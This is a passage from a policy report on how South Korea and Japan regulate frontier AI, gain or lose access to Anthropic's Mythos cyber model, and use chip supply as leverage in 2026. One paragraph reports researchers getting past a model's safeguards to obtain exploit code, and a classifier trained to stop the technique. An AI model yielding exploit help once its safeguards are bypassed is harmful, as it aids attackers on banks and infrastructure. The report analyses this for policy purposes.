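On 11 November officials proposed binding rules only for highly capable systems that pose one of a few specific risks. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover everything else. A fuller outline on 18 November listed the risks: cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI that seriously disrupts society.

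Under the outline, providers of such systems would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer the government's questions. The government could recommend further measures and then order them. It could penalize a company for failing to report or defying the authorities, but not just for having poor safeguards, which the working group called an "indirect" system. Foreign services would be covered once their use in Japan reached a level the group has not specified.

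The group has also not settled how to measure capability. One member warned that developers will need less and less compute, so the law should also use tests of what a model can do. Korea's compute threshold has the same problem. Japan can still avoid it, but only if J-AISI grows enough to do the testing.

Six companies gave their views on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese branch called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding duties to report serious incidents and publish regular risk assessments. It wanted countries to accept the same evaluation and report, and it wanted Japan to count reports under the Hiroshima Process towards any legal duty. Shared evaluations and reports would save everyone work, but Japan would depend heavily on tests that others had designed.

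Google asked the government not to impose duties before release, and to limit incident reports to cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. Like BSA's proposal in Korea, this limit would leave out near misses. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, was more worried about enforcement. It feared that if the rules did not reach foreign providers, companies that took precautions in Japan would carry an unfair share of the burden.

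On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill along these lines. Providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures against cyberattacks, and the rules seem aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), a report from the Japanese news agency Jiji Press. The government still had to finalise the bill and submit it to the Diet.

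Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reported fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), on-site inspections and prison terms of up to a year. The outline of 18 November contained no such figures, so they are best treated as provisional.

### One model in two countries

Suppose an American company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it in Seoul and Tokyo on the same day. Three months later, criminals use it to break into a bank in each city. The table shows what each government could demand from the company, assuming the model also meets Korea's two other conditions for high-performance AI.

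| | Korea's AI Basic Act | Japan's AI Promotion Act | Japan's November 2026 outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Assess and reduce risks; no duty to hand over the model | No specific duty | Safety measures, but possibly only from release |
| After release | Submit the results to MSIT; appoint a representative if large enough | Cooperate with government measures | Answer the government's requests for reports |
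| After the break-in | Notify MSIT within 24 hours, under a draft notice | Government may ask questions and give advice | Report serious harm; no deadline yet |
| If the company refuses | Corrective order, then a fine of up to 30 million won; possible suspension | No penalty | Recommendation, order, then a penalty of unknown size |

Korea's main advantage is that MSIT should already have the company's own risk assessment when the break-in happens. It could check whether the company had foreseen this kind of attack and what it had promised to do about it. Japanese officials would first have to ask for such a document, and the company could decline. Korea's fine adds little, since it is tiny for a large developer and the grace period still applies.

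If Japan adopts the outline, its system will be much more like Korea's. Both will mostly punish companies for defying the government rather than for releasing an unsafe model. If Faisal's figures are right, Japan's maximum fine would be about thirty times Korea's. Neither country would have a clear right to test a model before release. The working group wants to expand J-AISI's role but has not said whether developers would have to give it access.

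### Which design works better

The main argument for Japan's original law is that it puts little burden on companies that pose little danger. A Japanese start-up does not have to work out whether its chatbot needs a label or belongs to a special legal class, both common sources of confusion in Korea. The government could also watch how the technology developed before deciding which duties to impose. The November proposal would keep some of this advantage because it adds duties only for highly capable systems and a short list of risks.

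The argument for Korea's approach is that a government needs information before an emergency, and that the companies it most needs to question are the ones it can least rely on to cooperate voluntarily. Japan's experience supports this. Fifteen months after the Act came fully into force, the working group concluded that the government needed the power to collect information, backed by penalties.

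International rankings do little to settle the matter. The 2026 index of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, kept Japan in its top tier but moved Korea to the second for the first time, even though Korea had just brought a binding law into force. One reason was that Japan had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. The index measures commitments to human rights and democratic values, so it is little guide to how well either country can supervise a frontier developer.

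Haggard and McKinney (2026), two former American diplomats, are more optimistic about both designs in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*. They argue that Korea's rules apply in practice to every frontier developer because all of them have Korean users, and that Japan, one of the world's largest technology markets, can influence developers through guidance. The claim about Korea goes too far, since Korean users alone do not bring a model under Article 32. The claim about Japan was already in doubt by November, when the working group reported that companies had refused to cooperate.

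Haggard and McKinney also advise people who propose safety rules to present them as a way to make Korean and Japanese AI trustworthy enough to export. This framing could win support from domestic companies, but it gives foreign developers no new reason to comply.

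## April to August 2026: access to Mythos given and withdrawn

The Korean and Japanese laws cover what each government can demand of a foreign developer. In the spring of 2026, both governments wanted Anthropic to voluntarily give them access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding ways into computer systems. They wanted to use it on their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Organisations in both countries got access at the start of June. Ten days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its newest models.

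### What Mythos could do

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, on 7 April. Mythos can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, it carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, according to RUSI, a London defence and security think tank.

The same model that helps a bank find and repair flaws in its systems can help a criminal exploit them. Anthropic therefore kept Mythos off general sale and gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Nvidia, in a programme called Project Glasswing. By the start of June these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that a general release would need much stronger safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other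 developer had built.

Anthropic also expected many rivals to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. That gave defenders only a short head start, and most of the work comes after the model has found a flaw, when people have to check it, tell the software's maker and install the fix. A country that got Mythos late would have less time to do this.

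In the first weeks, the UK institute was the only body outside the United States with access to Mythos, as the Korean news site Digital Today reported.

### Japan's route through the US Treasury

On 12 May, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Satsuki Katayama, Japan's minister for finance and financial services, that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would get access to Mythos within two weeks. Katayama made this public ten days later, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026). Japan's three largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, expected access at about the same time.

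On 14 May Prime Minister Takaichi called the search for flaws a "race against time" and said she was giving instructions to draw up and carry out concrete measures. She was meeting Masaaki Taira, the ruling party's head of cybersecurity strategy, who wanted stronger defences for every operator of critical infrastructure. The same day, Japan's Financial Services Agency launched a working group of financial institutions, the Bank of Japan, IT companies and Anthropic's Japanese branch, according to MLex's *Japan moves to address cybersecurity threats from Mythos, frontier AI* (2026). The regulator was thus planning its response with Anthropic, whose model had made the threat obvious.

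The agency followed up on 22 May by asking financial institutions to put their top managers in charge of the problem and to consider shutting down their own systems if nothing else would stop an attack. A bank might, for example, suspend online banking for a day to keep an intruder out of customers' accounts.

Anthropic granted access on 2 June, about a week later than Bessent had indicated, when it added some 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing. The new partners included the Japanese government and several financial institutions. The digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, welcomed the wider access for "like-minded nations". Japan counts 15 industries as critical infrastructure, including electricity and water, but the government did not disclose whether any company outside finance had access, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to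 boost cyber defence* (2026). The banks may have received access first because their own minister had negotiated for it.

Japan was also looking for a second supplier. OpenAI had granted access to one of its models by 29 May, judging by a reporter's question in a press conference transcript from Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026).

### Korea's route through the company

On 14 April, Korea's science ministry, MSIT, asked the security chiefs of about 30,000 companies to check their defences, and on 30 April it issued further guidance. Lee Haemin, a member of the National Assembly, complained that Britain had secured access to Mythos through its institute while Korea, which wanted to be one of the world's top three AI powers, had not. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote on 28 April that the government would look closely at joining Glasswing, with K-AISI at the centre of the effort.

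MSIT officials, joined by Korea's intelligence service, financial regulator and other agencies, met Anthropic's head of global policy, Michael Sellitto, on 11 May. They proposed a joint response with Korean companies and asked for information to help them prepare before Anthropic made flaws public. They also tried to use the AI Basic Act to their advantage. One official told Digital Today that foreign companies were keen to see how Korea would apply its law, and that Korea had offered to "contribute in this process".

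Korea faced two obstacles to joining Glasswing. The White House reportedly opposed admitting more organisations, and Korea had no memorandum of understanding with Anthropic. Kim Myung-joo, the director of K-AISI, pointed out that Japan and Canada had such agreements and had still not been admitted.

Four Korean organisations nevertheless joined on 2 June: the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), a public body that responds to hacking incidents, and the companies SK Telecom, SK hynix and Samsung Electronics. The memorandum came on 18 June, so it cannot have been a condition of joining.

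Investment may have helped more. All three companies had recently put money into Anthropic, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations including Korean firms and government* called the inclusion of Samsung and SK hynix a natural extension of that relationship. Both also make memory chips, which Anthropic needs, like other AI developers. But Anthropic said it chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and Samsung could probably have qualified on that ground alone.

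K-AISI was not among the reported members, even though Bae had wanted to build Korea's participation around it. The UK institute had received Mythos to test the model's capabilities, while Korea received it mainly to look for flaws in Korean systems. That work could make Korean networks safer, but it gave Korea's evaluators little new insight into a frontier model.

When the American order came, Korea's new Project Glasswing members had login details for Mythos but had not begun to use it, Shin (2026) reported on 14 June in *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership in jeopardy*. In the meantime, MSIT used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker Anthropic model, for simulated attacks, and some Korean companies used a cybersecurity model from OpenAI.

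Korea's banks faced an additional obstacle because the network separation rule keeps their internal systems apart from the internet, which makes it hard to use a model that runs on a developer's servers. The Financial Services Commission decided in May to ease the rule. In September, a second phase extended the easing to other financial firms and electronic payment companies so that more of them could test frontier models for cyber defence, according to the commission's *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026).

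### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US Commerce Department requiring it to end access to both versions for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered a Samsung engineer in Korea as well as a Korean engineer on Anthropic's staff in California. Export controls can apply within the United States because American rules may treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export.

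Anthropic then switched both models off for all users, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time.

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code.

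Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair legal process, but said this directive had not followed one. It also warned that the same standard, applied to all developers, would stop nearly every new release. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its comparison with other models is still a serious point, because an order against one model does little for security if attackers can get the same help from another.

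The two versions came back at different speeds.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general sale | Glasswing partners only |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | US government approves its return to some American organisations |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted; talks continue on other partners, including foreign ones |
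| 1 July | Back on sale worldwide | Anthropic announces that access is restored |

Anthropic gave no separate date for its Japanese and Korean partners. They may have waited longer than its American partners, which had a head start of at least a few days.

To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches a conversation and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to important models and their safeguards before release, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for the testers' research and advance access to its reports on threats.

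Washington had gotten a frontier model's safeguards changed in less than three weeks. No middle power has done anything comparable alone. Customers in Seoul and Tokyo received the altered model, with its extra false alarms, and Anthropic described no role for either government in the decision. The United States had more influence partly because its officials had testers with the expertise to examine the new safeguards, but mostly because of its jurisdiction. The Commerce Department could stop sales everywhere outside the United States, whereas MSIT could at most suspend a service in Korea.

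### Reactions in Tokyo and Seoul

The Japanese government played the matter down. Katayama had posted on X that the understanding between the Japanese finance ministry and the US Treasury had not changed, according to a reporter's question in the Japanese Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). The post made sense if she hoped to regain access through Bessent, but that understanding had not prevented an order from the Commerce Department.

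In Seoul, an MSIT official said the ministry was "calmly working to clarify the facts" with Anthropic, and a group led by the National Security Office discussed what to do. Ha Jung-woo, who had recently left his post as the president's AI secretary, wrote that this was what happened to a country that depended on others for AI, and that "this kind of thing can keep happening at any time".

Korea kept working with Anthropic. The company opened its Seoul office on 17 June, while both models were still switched off, and signed its memorandum with the government the next day. Korea had little reason to punish Anthropic for an order that came from the US government, and it would need the company's help to regain access.

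It is unclear how much access either country lost in practice. The order covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Read literally, this left partners free to use the older Mythos Preview. The Asia Business Daily reported that Korea's participation in Glasswing had stopped, but the reporter who questioned Katayama on 16 June still described Japan as able to use the technology.

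Ha returned to government as standing vice-chair of the presidential council on AI and repeated his warning at his first press conference, on 31 August. He said that controls on the best models could come back at any time and that "disparities in access to leading AI models could cause gaps in national capabilities". He concluded that Korea must keep its own ability to build frontier models (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). He also wanted a review of whether Korea's existing model-building project could narrow the gap.

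### Japan's revised Basic Plan

Japan published a draft revision of its AI Basic Plan on 19 June, a week after the American order. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reports that the draft was written with models such as Mythos in mind. The cabinet adopted the revised plan on 14 July, less than seven months after the first one. The passages on cyberattacks in the adopted English text refer to "highly capable frontier AI" and do not name Mythos.

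The cyber measures are part of a package called Project YATA-Shield. Ministries will use frontier models to look for flaws in the government's most important systems. They will also send warnings to operators of critical infrastructure and to software companies, and try out measures in finance before extending them to other industries. This should eventually help with the gap Taira had complained about, though the measures tried in finance will reach water and power companies later.

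Under *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026), J-AISI is to evaluate frontier models "proactively" to help prevent threats to national security, and to examine how good they are at cyberattack and defence. It is also to collect reports of flaws and incidents from abroad, help write guidelines on AI agents, contribute to international standards and share information in a crisis.

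Perhaps the most useful change is a smaller one, a procedure the government wants for passing J-AISI's results to the ministries that write and apply the rules. Without it, even very good testing might change nothing. If testers found that a model could disable a power grid, the ministry responsible for electricity should hear about it through this procedure and could then tell the grid's operators what to fix.

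J-AISI will still need developers' consent to test a model before release, and the US government will have to be willing to let them give it. The Japanese government did promise to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act in light of frontier models, and that review led to the November proposals.

The cabinet also wants Japan to avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company". The plan's stated reason is that Japan wants to be free to choose which AI handles the data from its factories and public services, though the aim sounds like a response to the events of June. Avoiding such dependence is hard to reconcile with YATA-Shield, which needs the best available models, and those are American. Part of the government's answer is to make others more dependent on Japan's chips, equipment and materials.

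### Good access or independence

In May, both governments acted on the belief that their safety depended on good relations with foreign developers. After June, Ha and others stressed that nobody could count on access to those developers' models.

Japan and South Korea have a strong case for seeking their own access to Mythos, but only for systems that Glasswing partners do not maintain. Many of those partners maintain software used worldwide. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Busan becomes safer whether or not any Korean has used Mythos. But Microsoft will not check a Japanese bank's in-house payment system or a program that only Korean government offices use.

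The June order shows that Ha was right about reliability. It came without public warning, over a dispute that involved neither country, and it made no exception for close allies. The suspension did little harm because it was short and the Koreans had not started work. A suspension would do much more harm if banks relied on the model to check each change to their software. Using OpenAI as a second supplier protects a country if one company withdraws its product, but not if Washington restricts both.

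For such cases, Brookings recommends keeping open-weight models, which a user can download and run without the developer's help. These could do some of the work, since Anthropic found that much weaker models could handle the tasks in Amazon's report. But they would miss flaws that only the best model can find, and an attacker with a stronger model could exploit those flaws. A domestic model would have the same weakness unless Korea or Japan could bring it close to the frontier.

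Unreliable access is still worth having, because a flaw that a bank finds with Mythos in June and then fixes stays fixed even if the bank loses the model in July. A middle power should therefore have its systems, staff and rules ready before access arrives. Korea's ten idle days are a stronger reason to prepare in this way than to spend years on a national substitute, although a country might want one for other reasons.

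Middle powers could get more from the same access by cooperating. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published on 3 June, draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger together. Japanese and Korean companies use much of the same software, so a flaw that a bank in Tokyo finds with Mythos may well exist in Seoul too. Passing on the warning takes little effort, and the recipient does not need the model to act on it. Governments would have to be careful about whom they told, since attackers could use a leaked warning about an unrepaired flaw. They would also still need somebody with access to a strong model to find the flaws, and a directive like the one in June could cut off every foreign partner on the same day.

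## 2019 to 2026: chips and chip materials as leverage

Japan's revised AI plan relies on other countries' need for its chips, equipment and materials, and many in Korea hope their country's memory chips can play a similar role. Withholding supply is the one way a middle power could slow a frontier developer that doesn't need its market. Governments have used chip supply to apply pressure several times since 2019, with mixed results.

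### From a silicon disc to an AI processor

An AI processor starts as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. A machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the photoresist, and other machines etch the pattern into the wafer. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Nvidia designs processors but owns no chip factory, so it pays TSMC in Taiwan to make them.

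Memory companies make HBM separately from the processor by stacking eight, twelve or more memory chips and connecting them vertically. The stacks then go next to the processor in the same package. A processor can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so without HBM much of its speed would be wasted.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Approximate world share |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO (Japan) | Half |
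| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and others (Japan) | 90 per cent |
| Coating tools | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 90 per cent |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100 per cent |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC (Taiwan) | 70 per cent |
| HBM | SK hynix and Samsung (Korea) | 83 per cent |

The HBM share comes from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), which gives SK hynix 50 per cent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 and the American company Micron 18. The other shares, which tend to change slowly, are rounded industry estimates from 2024 and 2025. Chanlett-Avery and Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, put Korea's share of HBM at roughly 90 per cent, which is higher than Counterpoint's figure for any of the last five quarters it lists.

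These suppliers depend on one another. SK hynix needs Dutch lithography machines, Japanese photoresist and American etching tools to make its memory. ASML gets the light sources for its EUV machines from a subsidiary in California. Micron, the only large alternative to the Korean companies, makes much of its memory in Japan and Taiwan.

### Japan's controls on Korea, 2019

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced tighter controls on exports to Korea of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (a film for flexible screens). Japanese companies could previously ship all three under general licences lasting up to three years. From 4 July they needed individual licences, and a review could take about 90 days.

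The Japanese government said it had lost confidence in South Korea's export controls. Most Koreans saw the move as punishment for 2018 rulings in which South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War.

Korea looked very exposed because, in early 2019, over 90 per cent of its imported photoresist and fluorinated polyimide came from Japan, along with about 44 per cent of its hydrogen fluoride. But Japan never cut off supply completely. It approved a shipment of photoresist in early August, and neither Samsung nor SK hynix appears to have halted a production line.

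Hydrogen fluoride was the easiest of the three to replace. LG Display had switched to other sources by about October 2019, and the Korean company Soulbrain could make high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride in volume by January 2020. SK Materials began producing the gas form in June 2020. Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell from about $67 million in 2018 to about $9 million in 2020.

Photoresist for EUV machines was much harder to replace. Korean buyers found some at a Belgian plant that Japan's JSR partly owned, and the American company DuPont agreed to make it in Korea. Japan was still Korea's main source several years later.

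The dispute hurt Japanese suppliers. Stella Chemifa, a leading maker of hydrogen fluoride, shipped about a quarter less of its high-purity product in the year to March 2020, and its operating profit fell by about a third. Korean consumers also boycotted Japanese goods, and by the autumn Japan's beer exports to Korea had fallen almost to nothing. Korea complained to the World Trade Organization and came close to ending an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan.

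Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after South Korea's new president took office and his government said that a Korean foundation would compensate the former workers. This gave Japan much of what it probably wanted, but it took nearly four years and a change of president, so the controls did little to bring it about. They also gave Korean companies a lasting reason to find other suppliers.

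### Controls on equipment for China, 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. American toolmakers feared that Japanese and Dutch rivals would take their business, and US officials pressed both governments to adopt similar rules. The three countries reached an understanding in January 2023. From 23 July that year, Japan required export licences for 23 types of equipment, including tools for cleaning, coating and etching. From 1 September, the Netherlands required them for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet (EUV). The Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch rules named China.

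Chinese companies stocked up before the deadlines and through gaps in the rules. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor more advanced than many people had thought the controls would allow. The Chinese company SMIC had made it without EUV. The controls probably still slowed China, because making such chips with older machines takes more steps and produces more defective chips.

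Japanese and Dutch companies lost little at first because orders for older equipment made up for the blocked sales. China responded with its own supply controls in July 2023, when it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optics, would require licences.

Japan and the Netherlands were able to deny China equipment partly because the United States supported them. Neither could have done so for long if the other, or the American toolmakers, had kept selling. They wanted to keep a capability out of China and did not ask it to do anything in return for lifting the controls. Denying a capability is easier than making another government or a company change its behaviour.

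China provides the best recent example of supply leverage against the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export several rare earth metals and the magnets made from them. Carmakers in several countries soon ran short, and by early July Washington had lifted new restrictions on selling chip design software to China as part of a deal to restore supply. China had few competitors, its customers had small stocks, and Washington could easily reverse its own recent restrictions. China also doesn't rely on the United States for its defence.

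### Five conditions, tested on HBM

These cases suggest that a threat to withhold supply is most likely to work if the buyer has few substitutes and small stocks, the supplier can afford the lost sales, the buyer can do what the supplier asks, and the buyer's government has no stronger way to retaliate. HBM is the best test for Korea because it is scarce and close to the end of the supply chain.

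Suppose Korea stopped all HBM exports for 30 days and offered to resume them if American developers agreed to give K-AISI every new frontier model a month before release. The calculation needs four numbers.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Korean HBM sales per quarter | $16.3 billion | Bernstein's estimates, July to September 2026 |
| Korean share of world HBM | 83 per cent | Counterpoint Research, April to June 2026 |
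| Nvidia's data-centre sales per quarter | $107.6 billion | Nvidia, quarter ending 25 October 2026 |
| HBM that buyers hold in stock | 8 weeks' use | Assumption |

*삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports that the investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate HBM sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Bernstein's growth rates imply that the two were almost level in the previous quarter, when Counterpoint had SK hynix far ahead. The split between them is therefore uncertain, but this matters little here because the embargo would cover both.

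Micron could not replace Korea's 83 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) within months. SK hynix said in October that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and that its memory output was in effect sold out until 2029. But buyers can make a limited supply go further. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (Kwon and Park, 2026) reported that some planned to use stacks of eight chips instead of twelve. The Swiss bank UBS expects Samsung and SK hynix to ship 80 per cent of the world's HBM in 2027, measured by storage capacity, so Korea's position looks safe for another year. After that, China's CXMT may become a competitor. It raised its share of all DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, from 4 to 10 per cent in a year, though American companies may be unwilling or unable to buy from it.

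With eight weeks of HBM in stock and Micron still delivering, buyers could keep operating at full speed for about 9.6 weeks (8 ÷ 0.83). A 30-day embargo would end long before then, so Nvidia might not have to cancel any orders. If the stock covered only two weeks, it would run out after about 17 days. Nvidia could then lose up to $13 billion of sales in the remaining 13 days, assuming all its data-centre sales need HBM.

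The true figure for stocks is hard to find, and the evidence is mixed. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) described a build-up of stocks in February. By late October, industry sources expected the leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two or three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). TrendForce expected DRAM shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. A shortage usually means small stocks, but it also gives large buyers a reason to hoard.

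Korean companies would delay or lose about $5.3 billion of HBM sales in 30 days. This is less painful than it sounds because HBM brought in only about a tenth of SK hynix's revenue in the third quarter, when the company's operating profit was 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion), or 80 per cent of sales (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). SK hynix could also use some of the same factory space for conventional memory, as it did earlier in 2026 when its newest HBM was delayed. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found HBM selling at close to the same price as conventional DRAM.

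The bigger cost of an embargo would come later, because SK hynix would have to break long-term contracts, even if it was not to blame. It has these contracts with 14 large customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and customers have backed their commitments with deposits. If SK hynix broke the contracts, Nvidia and others would have good reason to pay Micron to build more factories, much as Korea's chipmakers turned to Soulbrain after 2019.

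Nvidia has far more money at stake than Korea's HBM makers. Once stocks ran out, an embargo could block nearly $1 billion of its data-centre sales a day, against about $180 million of Korean HBM sales. Data centres now bring in almost all of Nvidia's revenue, which totalled $115.8 billion for the quarter. Nvidia also has $390 billion in commitments to suppliers, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

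However, an embargo would affect frontier models much less. It would slow the growth of computing power, but chips already in data centres would keep working. OpenAI or Anthropic could finish training its next model and release it while the dispute went on.

Developers could meet a demand for testing by K-AISI far more easily than a demand to stop training larger models, and they have agreed to similar tests in Britain. But most Korean HBM goes into processors from companies such as Nvidia, which can't promise access to OpenAI's models. Google is an exception because it both designs its own processors and trains frontier models. In December 2025, according to Draudt-Véjares and Lee, Samsung's latest HBM passed the quality test for Google's next processors. Even Google might need permission from the US government, which interrupted British testing in September 2026.

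HBM thus does well on substitutes and fairly well on cost, but how it does on stocks is uncertain. The demand could be met if the American government allowed it, but what the government would do otherwise is unclear.

### How Washington could reply

Since December 2024, Korean companies have needed an American licence to sell advanced HBM to China, even when they make it in Korea. The legal basis is the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology or tools. A similar rule could limit Korean memory sales to other customers, and the Commerce Department could stop American toolmakers from sending spare parts to Korean memory makers.

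Samsung and SK hynix also own large memory plants in China that need American equipment. The companies had open-ended permission to bring it in until the end of 2025, when the Commerce Department replaced that permission with one-year approvals. This gives Washington an opportunity to refuse each year.

Tariffs are another option. The 2025 trade deal set a 15 per cent tariff on most Korean goods, but not on those covered by Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. Steel, for example, faced 50 per cent, according to *U.S.-South Korea Relations in 2026* by Derr, Kim and colleagues. Brookings notes that the Section 232 framework also covers semiconductors and chipmaking equipment.

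The United States could also withhold processors. Nvidia has promised Korea 260,000 of its latest chips by 2030, for companies including Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. Korea's efforts to build its own models and the large cluster planned in Japan both depend on such chips. American officials could delay the necessary licences or attach conditions.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep adding these chips to its data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor must apply for one. The rule also makes it harder for foreign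 chip factories to show that the chips they make for certain customers are not restricted. Korea and Japan are not among the five countries, but their chipmakers may have to check some customers more carefully.

The American alliance is probably the hardest thing for South Korea to risk, because the country relies on American nuclear weapons to deter North Korea. Derr and colleagues call a strong and clear American commitment critical at a time when Washington wants South Korea to do more of its own defence. Japan also relies on American protection. Neither government is likely to endanger that protection for early access to a language model.

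Some of these replies would hurt the United States too. If the Commerce Department cut off parts for SK hynix's factories, Nvidia's shortage of HBM would get worse. Washington would more likely choose a reply that didn't affect memory production, such as tariffs on cars or a delay in sending processors to Korea. HBM fails the fifth condition because the United States has several replies that would hurt Korea more than America. Korea has only one strong threat, which it could use perhaps once.

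### Pax Silica and the draft letter

The United States has also organised its suppliers. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a grouping meant to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories. Japan and Korea joined early, and the EU followed in late June 2026, although France at first opposed it.

Membership could help Japan and Korea work with other buyers to find new sources of minerals or share stocks in an emergency. Both countries import many of the minerals their factories need, and China has shown that it will restrict their export. But the group's purpose is secure supply and competition with China, and it gives its members no role in checking how frontier developers test their models.

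Pax Silica may also limit what its members can do elsewhere. On 14 August Reuters reported a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI opportunity in June, a larger group than Pax Silica. Under the draft, as Brookings describes it, signing the Pax Silica declaration is a commitment that a country could not combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

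The draft's immediate target seems to have been China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined it and also signed the Pax Silica declaration. But the draft did not name China, and Brookings warns that its wording could cover projects unrelated to China. For example, American officials might object if Japan, Korea and the Netherlands agreed to coordinate exports of chip equipment and memory. They would have less reason to object to a network that only shares methods for testing models, though the draft set no clear boundary.

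The letter had no date, and Reuters could not establish whether or when the State Department would send it. The department declined to comment. The draft is evidence of what some American officials were considering, but it is not a rule that Japan or Korea has to follow. Even if it is never sent, it may make governments more careful, because they now know that Washington might treat an independent group as disloyal.

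### What supply can buy

Several analysts think Korea's factories can earn it better treatment without any threat. The Korean strategy that Draudt-Véjares and Lee describe is based on this idea. Kim Sung-han, Korea's national security adviser in 2022 and 2023, goes further in *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. He wants the US and Korea to lead in writing democratic standards for AI and to set up a permanent dialogue on AI, energy and chips, led jointly by the US National Security Council and Korea's presidential office.

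There is some evidence for this view. In July 2026 President Lee Jae Myung hosted a summit in San Francisco with the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Korea's largest companies. Korea announced $950 billion of AI projects, including a $500 billion deal between Nvidia and SK hynix, according to Chanlett-Avery and Lee. Few presidents of middle powers could bring those people together, and they came in large part because of chips. Samsung and SK hynix had also been among the first Korean organisations to get access to Mythos, perhaps partly because of their factories.

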